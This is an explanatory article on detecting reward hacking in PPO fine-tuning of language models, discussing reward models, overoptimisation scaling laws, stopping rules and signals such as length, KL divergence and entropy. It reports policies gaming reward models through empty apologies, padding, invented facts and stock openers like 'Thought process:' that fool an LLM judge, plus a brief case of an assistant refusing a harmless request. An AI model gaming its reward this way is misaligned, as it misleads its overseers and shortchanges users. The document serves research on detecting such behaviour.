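# Detecting reward hacking in PPO fine-tuning of language models from reward curves that jump and flatten

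## How PPO trains a language model on a reward model's scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers often use the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm for this last step. The reward model reproduces human judgement imperfectly, so the language model can gain a higher score from the reward model's errors without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. During training, developers see a few curves, chiefly the average score, and want to tell from them whether reward hacking is happening.

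Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the usual pipeline from scratch for the task of summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 human-written summaries, trained reward models on about 93,000 human comparisons, and then ran PPO against those reward models. During the PPO stage, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. A frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, stays in memory as the baseline for measuring the policy's drift.

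Suppose an online shop trains a support assistant, and a customer asks why her card shows two charges for one order. One response explains that the second charge is a hold that the bank will release within three days. Another apologises three times and explains nothing. The shop's reward model scores the explanation 1.0 and the apologies 1.8.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of a distribution over next words. Huang and colleagues read that number only at the token that marks the end of the response. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b, given prompt x, depends on two scores:

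P(a preferred to b | x) = exp r(x, a) / (exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, by lowering the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons. A difference between two scores is therefore a prediction in log odds. The shop's gap of 0.8 amounts to a forecast that 69% of labellers would pick the apologies.

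This procedure does not separate what the labellers cared about from what merely went along with it. If they tended to choose courteous responses, and those tended to contain the word "sorry", the reward model can learn to give a higher score for the word itself. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found errors of this sort in the test pairs on which their reward models departed furthest from human choices. The Chinese model gave higher scores to responses that were notably longer and often made up facts, while the English model gave lower scores to responses that honestly admitted to lacking information. Such disagreements are not rare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data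 69.6% of the time. Part of the shortfall is noise in the labels, since the labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs.

Because the formula contains only a difference, the scores have no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 1.8 on a billing question and 1.2 on a question about returns therefore do not show that the billing response was better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fixed the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. Each point on a reward curve is an average over a batch of prompts, so the curve can move when a batch contains more billing questions, even if the policy has not changed. On a fixed set of prompts, the offsets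 cancel, and a rise from 1.0 to 1.8 means that the reward model now predicts a preference for the newer responses.

### One PPO update

PPO uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model.

An update begins with a batch of prompts, to each of which the policy writes a response. The reward model scores the finished responses. The reference model then computes the probability that it would itself have given to every token the policy chose, and each token incurs a penalty wherever the policy has made it more likely than the reference model would. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it out, the reward at token t is

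r_t = −β (log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)),

with both probabilities conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the reward model's score goes on top at the last token. Suppose the assistant now opens with "Sorry" one time in five where the reference model did so one time in twenty. With β = 0.05, a value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used for most of its runs, that token costs 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. Averaged over responses, the sum of the log ratios estimates the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's.

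Next comes the question of which tokens deserve credit. Write V(s_t) for the critic's prediction before token t. The surprise at that token is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where γ discounts later reward, and the *advantage* of the token adds up this surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

When λ is near 0, the advantage estimate relies mostly on the critic's predictions, which may be wrong. As λ approaches 1, it relies more on the reward the response received, which is noisy. If the critic predicted about 1.0 for the billing question and the apologetic response earned 1.8, the response's tokens get positive advantages on the whole.

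The policy then changes so as to make tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less so. PPO's own contribution is a brake on this step. Let ρ_t be the probability of the token under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),

so once a good token has become more likely by the factor 1 + ε, pushing it further gains nothing in this update. The critic, for its part, moves its predictions towards the returns that came in, and the cycle starts again with fresh responses. The clip restrains how fast the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty restrains how far it ends up from where it began. Apologies therefore spread over many updates, and slowly at first if the policy seldom apologises, because it can only reinforce what it samples.

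### Where training settles

Taken over whole responses, the quantity that PPO maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected score minus the priced drift. Its ideal solution has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues take as the starting point for a method that does without reinforcement learning altogether:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for each prompt is −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

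Because of the exponential, small differences in score can change the ideal policy a lot. Suppose the shop's reference model answers the billing question with an empty apology 1% of the time and an explanation the other 99%, and that all responses of the same kind get the same score. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an apology by exp(0.8/0.05), or almost nine million, so nearly every response is an apology. The average score rises from about 1.0 to 1.8. The policy drifts about 4.6 nats from the reference model, which incurs a penalty of 0.23. The penalty slows the shift toward apologies but doesn't prevent it, because it is smaller than the gain in score.

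The curve must eventually flatten. With a cap on length there are finitely many possible responses, each with a finite score, so the ideal policy has a finite expected reward, and a run that gets close to it has little left to gain. Once nearly every response scores 1.8, the critic predicts 1.8 and the advantages shrink towards zero. A run against a perfect reward model would level off too. The curve would also flatten without the penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and the score of such a policy is constant.

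A real run can stall before it reaches the ideal policy, at a policy that small updates fail to improve, and the flat stretch of the score curve will look much the same as if it had reached the ideal. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that has the wrong target distribution and training that fails to approximate its target. The score curve can flatten in either case, and also when neither failure has occurred.

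### What a run logs

The *training record* is everything a run logs without judgement from outside the run: prompts, responses, scores, probabilities and gradients. Most people look at a few averages of this data, plotted against the training step.

| Logged quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Raw score | The reward model's average score for the batch, before any penalty |
| Score minus penalty | The raw score less β times the estimated drift, which is what PPO actually maximises |
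| KL estimate | How far the policy has drifted from the reference model, in nats, judged from the sampled responses |
| Response length | The average number of tokens per response |
| Token entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens |
| Perplexity | How uncertain the policy is, token by token, about the text it has just written (1 would be certainty) |
| Critic loss | The average squared error of the critic's predictions of future reward |

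All seven columns of the log come from the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, and none records whether the customer found out why her card showed two charges.

Some of the numbers also depend on implementation choices. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it gives the same token a different probability at each pass, which makes the KL estimate unreliable. The raw and penalised scores can also behave differently. When the policy drifts further from the starting model to raise its raw score, the KL penalty can grow almost as fast, so the penalised score barely moves. Anyone reporting that "the reward has flattened" therefore needs to specify which score they mean. Below, *proxy reward* means the raw score, and a *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the proxy reward stays roughly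 flat.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

*True quality* is how well a response does what the shop intended, whether or not anyone has measured it. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through the reward's errors rather than through better true quality, and an *exploit* is a particular behaviour that does this, such as apologising in place of explaining. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert cites a similar exchange from 2023, in which a user asked how to kill all Python processes on a server and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 apologised and declined to recommend harming processes. He warns against blaming the training algorithm alone, since data guidelines and system prompts also shape such refusals. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists other exploits, including response length, markdown formatting,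 stock phrases and emojis. It attributes the problem to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy moves away from the responses that model was trained to score. The paper's experiments use RLOO and GRPO, relatives of PPO that have no critic and compare each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which proxy reward rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised assistant also earns high scores on new prompts, but those scores don't measure true quality accurately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked the rise and fall of true quality with a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for true quality and isn't used in training. Hacking can start well before true quality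 falls. For example, an assistant may learn to explain charges better while also learning to apologise needlessly. The reward model mistakenly rewards the needless apologies, even though customers are still better off overall.

For a formal definition, the usual source is Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

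J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

that is, two policies which the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The explaining assistant and the apologising one are such a pair. An incomplete proxy need not be hackable. In Skalse and colleagues' example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, a proxy that pays equally for two of them never reverses the true ranking. A proxy that pays for the attic alone does, because it puts a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

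Harmless proxies of this kind are scarce. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies alike. A non-trivial harmless proxy does exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. A language model's probabilities shift continuously, so it is closer to the case of all stochastic policies than to the finite case, although no network of fixed size can express every possible policy.

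But nearly every learned reward satisfies Skalse and colleagues' definition, so it is not much use for detecting reward hacking in a given run. It establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, but not whether training will move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict one in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the untrained assistant resolves 60 complaints in a hundred, the assistant at its peak 75, and the assistant that maximises the proxy 65. The proxy is not hackable under this definition, since 65 is more than 60. Training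 past the peak has still lost the shop ten resolved complaints in every hundred, which is overoptimisation.

Deciding between these descriptions requires numbers like 60, 75 and 65, which the training record does not contain. They come from an *audit*, in which a judge of true quality that is independent of the training reward checks sampled responses. Without an audit, the shop's operator sees only that the score rises from 1.0 to 1.8 over a short stretch of training and stays there, while the KL estimate holds at about 4.6 nats. The ideal policy would have the same average score and the same drift if the 1% of responses that scored 1.8 had been the only clear explanations instead of useless apologies, and the other 99% had been muddled. The operator therefore can't tell from the curves alone whether the responses got better or the policy exploited the reward model.

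## The view that the reward curve can show when to stop

The shop's operator has a single run and no audit, which makes the reward curve hardest to read. Most developers know more. They have trained earlier policies against similar reward models, and people or a stronger model have judged the responses from some of those runs. If true quality rises and falls in a regular way as the policy drifts, a developer can measure the pattern once and use it to decide when to stop later runs. On this view, the curve only has to show roughly when more training stops improving the responses, even if it can't identify an exploit.

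### A law for the rise and fall of true quality

Measuring the pattern takes many judgements of quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced human labellers with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, scoring the policy's responses with the gold model during training.

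The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and let R be the gain in gold reward since the start. The curves then fit

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Both coefficients come from the fit, and this β is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty on drift in the PPO objective. A larger α makes the gold reward climb faster, and a larger β makes it slow and reverse sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several others, not by deriving it from theory, and they note that it probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

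Some of Gao and colleagues' findings would let a developer apply a measurement from one run to another. A single value of α worked for all proxy sizes, and β changed smoothly with size, which made the peak gold score predictable from the proxy's size. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a smaller one, so a smaller policy might serve to calibrate a larger one, though they compared only two policy sizes. When they added a KL penalty, the gold reward at a given KL divergence stayed the same, and the penalty had an effect like stopping early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on hyperparameters.

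The setup probably understates the problem. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and reward models tend to share errors. Gao and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on overoptimisation, and expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

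### Locating the peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. Differentiating gives

R′(d) = α − β ln d − β,

which is zero at ln d = α/β − 1, positive before that point and negative after it. At the peak the bracket in the formula equals β, so the height of the peak is βd.

With invented coefficients α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at about 1.4, where ln d = 1.25, d is about 3.5 and the KL divergence is about 12 nats. The peak is broad, so stopping at 6 nats would still give 1.33, and continuing to 24 nats would give 1.29. The whole gain disappears only at about 90 nats. A fairly crude stopping rule can therefore still be useful.

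But the location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. With α still at 0.9, a β of 0.5 puts the peak at 5 nats and a β of 0.3 puts it at 55, so a developer can't locate the peak usefully with rough values from someone else's run.

The developer also can't get α and β by fitting the formula to the proxy reward, because they describe the gold curve. When Gao and colleagues fitted the same formula to the proxy scores, they got much lower values of β and trusted the fits less. At high drift, the proxy scores rose above the fits and grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If a proxy fit gave α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the formula would put the peak at nearly nine million nats. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. A proxy reward that is linear in d therefore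 climbs at a steady rate, and its shape doesn't show when the gold reward began to fall.

A few early audits would get around this, because gold scores at two early checkpoints are enough to solve for the formula's two unknowns. Gao and colleagues tested whether fits made at low drift extrapolate to higher drift. In the invented example, audits at d = 1 and d = 2 would measure gains of 0.90 and about 1.25. An error of 0.045 in the later audit would move the predicted peak from 12 nats to about 9 or 18, depending on its direction. Stopping at either point would still bring a gain of about 1.37, against a best possible 1.40. This seems to me the best case for the view, but it still needs a few early audits and a run that follows the law.

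### How much drift the comparisons can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which, unlike PPO, learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

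Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approach that question from theory. They assume that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

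where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, illustrates the limit set by K. When n is large, the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, and choosing it produces a little less than ln n nats of drift. The limit set by M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data provide no basis for choosing among the rest.

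If this is right, a developer can estimate before training how much drift to allow, since the useful amount grows with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they reached followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. In that case ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) once they added noise to the labels.

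However, they did not train a policy. They selected among responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, or reweighted them, and their best-of-n runs reached a KL divergence of only about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. A KL budget taken from these experiments would probably stop a PPO run too early.

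### Reward against the square root of drift

An older proposal uses no gold scores. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO against a reward model fitted to human preferences. They used low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added parameters, here about 0.2% of the model's total. Over most of the range they explored, the proxy reward rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

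Near the starting point, a plot of the score against the square root of the KL divergence should be a straight line. If training moves the policy a small distance t in a direction that raises the score, the score rises in proportion to t. The KL divergence rises in proportion to t², because it has its minimum, zero, at the start. The gain in score is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. For the policy that maximizes the PPO objective, the constant is √2 times the standard deviation of the scores under the reference model.

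To find where reward stops rising linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, Sun and colleagues reversed the usual KL penalty and rewarded the policy for drifting. In that run, the linear relation no longer held once the square root passed 0.4, and the reward flattened or began to fall. They suggested that developers monitor the ratio between the two quantities as a sign of overoptimisation.

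Their own results suggest that the warning would come late. They measured divergence per token, and 0.4 corresponds to about 0.16 nats per token if both of their plots use that unit. The policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model, judged by a pool of language models, peaked between roughly 0.05 and 0.12 nats and fell beyond that. If so, quality was already falling while the reward still followed the line. The break also appeared only in a run designed to produce it.

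A more basic problem is that the derivation does not include true quality. The slope depends on the spread of the proxy scores, and a bend shows that the policy is no longer close to its starting point. At the shop, the ratio is 0.8 divided by the square root of 4.6, or 0.37, regardless of which kind of response became more common.

### Stopping at the plateau

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, make the most direct claim for the plateau, but they first change the reward that PPO maximises. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a response from the reference model and passes the difference through a sigmoid:

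r_PAR = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference model's. The subtraction also removes any offset that depends only on the prompt. By default, PAR averages over ten reference responses, though a single one worked about as well.

At the start of training, the policy's score is close to the reference response's, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the policy learns quickly. As its lead over the reference grows, the incentive to increase it further fades. Raising the lead from 0 to 4 lifts the shaped reward from 0.50 to 0.98, but going from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so an exploit that produces extreme scores adds very little to the shaped reward. The cap also helps the critic, whose predictions become unstable when rewards grow very large.

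Fu and colleagues ran PPO on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Their reward model started from the same base model and was about 70% accurate on test pairs. At ten checkpoints, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model, with each pair presented in both orders.

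With PAR, the win rate rose and stayed high while the reward levelled off. After one epoch, the policy won 70.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for response length. Fu and colleagues conclude that the start of a plateau in the training reward is a practical signal to stop, so developers would not need to run external benchmarks throughout training. The exact stopping point mattered little because the win rate stayed high through a second epoch, whereas it declined under the two strongest rival methods.

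The unshaped run used the same model, data and algorithm, but its proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell. By the end of the epoch, it won 0.37% of comparisons with the starting model, with no correction for length in the comparison, and its responses had more than doubled in length. When asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy trained without shaping produced a nonsensical mix of technical and cosmic vocabulary. The plateau appeared in the shaped run, where it marked a good checkpoint, so a developer who took flattening as the sign of hacking would have stopped that run instead of the hacked one.

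That doesn't make a plateau reassuring in general, since every reward curve has to flatten eventually. Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid shifted to the right, which rises slowly at first, then abruptly, and then saturates. Reward hacking appeared later in that run, even though the reward had the same upper bound.

The level of the reward may be more informative than whether it has flattened. The reward model's predicted preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's win rates up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a reward about 1.4 higher than the reference response's, so a developer might distrust gains beyond that point. This threshold would not help the shop, whose apologies reach a predicted preference of only 0.69.

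Further unshaped PPO runs used HH-RLHF, a set of human preference comparisons, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Their curves, as Fu and colleagues describe them, differ a good deal:

| Unshaped PPO run | Proxy reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, UltraFeedback | Kept rising | Fell, to 0.37% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, HH-RLHF | Kept rising | Declined gradually after about 10,000 steps |
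| Gemma2-9B, HH-RLHF | Rose, then collapsed after about 2,600 steps | Hacking from about step 1,500, then a fall to zero |
| Llama3.1-8B, HH-RLHF | Rose, then collapsed from about step 2,500 | Hacking from about step 1,600, then a sharp fall |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, HH-RLHF | Rose gradually | Rose gradually |

A collapsing proxy reward is a clear warning, but in the Gemma2-9B run the collapse came about 1,100 steps after the hacking began. The proxy reward rose while Gemma2-2B got worse, and also while Qwen3-4B-Base improved. The judge, GPT-5-nano, is also imperfect. Two of the paper's authors labelled 200 comparisons from a PAR run by hand, and each agreed with the judge on about 75% of them.

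PAR hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run, but it produced more good checkpoints, so a rough stopping signal is enough. The evidence for the rule comes from dialogue data and mostly from PPO. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the proxy reward and the win rate diverged even with PAR, though less than without it.

### Other shapes of the true-quality curve

Most of these rules assume that true quality first rises and then falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simple exception of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant is harmless, like offsets in a reward model's scores that depend only on the prompt.

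Random noise need not cause a fall either. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of every proxy gain is real on average, however high the proxy goes. True quality would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not decline. Since the gold scores did decline, the proxies' errors must have been of some other kind.

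*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true reward can change under methods such as best-of-n, which select among a fixed model's responses without training it. As selection becomes stronger, true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. By assumption, the expected proxy reward rises in all four cases, so its curve can't distinguish them, but the right decision depends on which case applies. If true reward falls throughout, it is best not to use selection at all. If it falls and then rises, a developer who checks true reward early could give up just before it recovers.

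Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem according to which true reward turns at most once. As printed, it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, and that is too broad. Rank the shop's possible responses by proxy score. Let the lower half be useful (true reward 1), the next 40% empty apologies (0), the next 9% excellent explanations (1), and the top 1% a rarer exploit (0). The best of n draws falls below a given percentile x with probability xⁿ, so the expected true reward is

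0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

True reward is 0.59 for a single draw, 0.37 for the best of three, 0.71 for the best of twenty-five and 0.37 again for the best of a hundred. It falls, recovers and falls again, while the proxy score only rises. In best-of-n, true reward changes direction at most once as n grows if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but checking that condition requires true-quality scores. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best amount of selection also requires them.

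It is unclear how far this carries over to PPO. Khalaf and colleagues show that one of their selection methods comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy for the penalised objective when both reach the same expected proxy reward. The four shapes therefore describe how the true quality of ideal policies changes as the penalty weakens. A PPO run passes through checkpoints that are not ideal for any penalty, so its true quality may change differently.

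The shape also depends on which aspect of quality the audit measures. Sun and colleagues compared two public models, one from before PPO and one from after, released by AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for RLHF experiments. The win rate rose from 37.0% to 46.7%, but the share of correct facts in biographies the models wrote fell from 39.7% to 34.5%. AlpacaFarm's developers had picked the post-PPO checkpoint for its win rate.

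## The view that length, KL divergence and entropy reveal what the reward hides

Rules for stopping at the peak of true quality are based on the proxy reward, even when a few audits correct them. Other researchers have largely stopped relying on the reward curve. They argue that an exploit must change the responses, for example by adding padding or reducing variety, and that simple measurements of the text and its probabilities will show the change regardless of the score.

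### Pattern collapse

Zheng and colleagues stated this view clearly in 2023, after ordinary PPO failed in their experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language policy on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find that higher rewards meant better responses. The policy had settled into fixed ways of writing that earned abnormally high scores, which Zheng and colleagues called *pattern collapse*.

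They then looked for logged metrics that differed between runs that had produced good policies and runs that had produced bad ones. A collapsed policy wrote consistently longer responses and had lower perplexity, meaning it was more certain of each next token. Its KL divergence from the reference model also changed markedly when the scores stopped agreeing with human judgements. The scores themselves drifted away from their original distribution and developed a long tail, which a curve of average scores doesn't show.

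Zheng and colleagues recommended these indicators for catching instability and serious deviations, but found it hard to tell which of two similar policies was better. Early in training, length and perplexity moved in the same way under every variant of PPO they tried, including the few that stayed stable for a long time. They suspected a bias in the reward model. An alarm set on early growth in length would therefore have gone off in the stable runs too.

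### Response length

Length is the easiest of these numbers to interpret, and researchers have studied it most closely. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's gain in proxy reward came from writing more. They trained Llama-7B on three sets of preference data, each with its own reward model, and sorted the responses from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within a bucket, the responses are about equally long, so a difference in score must come from something else. The gain that length does not explain is

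Σ_b w_b (r̄_b,after − r̄_b,before),

where r̄_b is the average score in bucket b and w_b is the share of all responses, old and new, that fall into it.

| Preference data | Average length in tokens | Gain in proxy reward | Share not due to length | Win rate after PPO | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long-form questions) | 100, then 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
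| Stack (technical questions) | 203, then 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59, then 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer responses, and only 2.0% came from other changes. That estimate is unreliable because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with three times the KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together, and the share from other changes was 15.1%.

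The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues ran PPO without a reward model. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on how close a response comes to a target length L. The resulting policies beat the pre-PPO model about as often as policies trained on learned reward models did. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and may favour long responses. But such a bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with an average of 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO policy. Taking the longest of eight responses from the pre-PPO model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%.

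Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetitive padding and towards fuller description. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53%. So a policy trained only for length can still improve, at least by these judges' standards. Growth in length alone is weak evidence of hacking, since an assistant also writes more when it starts giving the date on which the bank will release a hold. The bucketed gain is more useful because it shows how far the proxy reward depends on length, it needs no audit, and the developer can use a low share to decide which responses to read.

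Later work supports the finding about reward models. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on comparisons balanced so that the longer response was better only half the time. On test pairs from the same dataset in which people preferred the shorter response, the reward model did better than chance on nine of ten task types. On pairs of responses from the model they meant to train with PPO, again where people preferred the shorter one, the reward model did no better than chance on eight of the ten. On summaries, it was right 72% of the time when the longer response was better and 34% when the shorter one was. A reward model can thus appear free of length bias on its own data and still reward length during PPO.

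Exploits can also make responses shorter. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of language models that grade answers, began with a training run in which this happened.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Stock openers such as "Thought process:" could get such a judge to mark an answer correct. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the policy learned this during training and ended up writing little except such openers. Its responses must have shrunk to a few tokens, and its KL divergence must have grown, because a pretrained model asked to solve a problem hardly ever stops after the opening phrase. A developer watching either number would have had good reason to read some samples, and a handful would have revealed the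 hack.

Response length can drift for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes runs in which a program checked the answers, yet the median response grew longer while correctness levelled off. Verma attributes this to how the training code averaged the loss. When every token in a batch counts equally, a long correct response influences the update more than a short one, so the policy learns to pad its responses.

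Average response length does not change when an exploit produces responses of ordinary length. This would happen if the shop's three apologies took up as many tokens as an explanation would.

### Entropy and perplexity

At each position in a response, the policy assigns a probability π(v) to every possible next token v. The token entropy is

H = −Σ_v π(v) log π(v),

averaged over positions. Perplexity, as Zheng and colleagues used it, is the exponential of the average of −log π over the tokens the policy wrote. If the policy samples those tokens from its own unaltered distribution, the logarithm of perplexity is simply an estimate of entropy. A developer who sees both fall has learned one thing.

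Verma calls entropy the most predictive number on the dashboard. The warning sign is a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05, equivalent to perplexity falling from about 1.5 to 1.05, after which the responses to a prompt become nearly identical. An exploit that consists of a template will produce this pattern, as the stock openers presumably did.

A correct template will also lower entropy. If the bank has one rule for duplicate charges, a good assistant should explain it in much the same way each time. Verma also traces most entropy collapse to the clip in the training objective. With ε = 0.2, the objective gives no further benefit for raising a token's probability in one round of updates once it has gone from 1% to 1.2%, or from 50% to 60%. Rare tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to good answers, and the policy concentrates on what it already does. Verma's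 first remedy is to raise the upper clip limit to 0.28, which doesn't change the reward.

Some exploits barely lower entropy. Zheng and colleagues' Chinese reward model favoured long responses containing invented facts, and a policy can invent different facts for every question.

### The spread of scores

The standard deviation of the scores in a batch can also change before the average does. It matters most in GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. If a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, and a fraction p pass, the standard deviation within the group is √(p(1 − p)). This is zero when all the responses pass or all fail, and the group then provides no learning signal. Verma advises treating a spread near zero as a warning even if the average looks normal.

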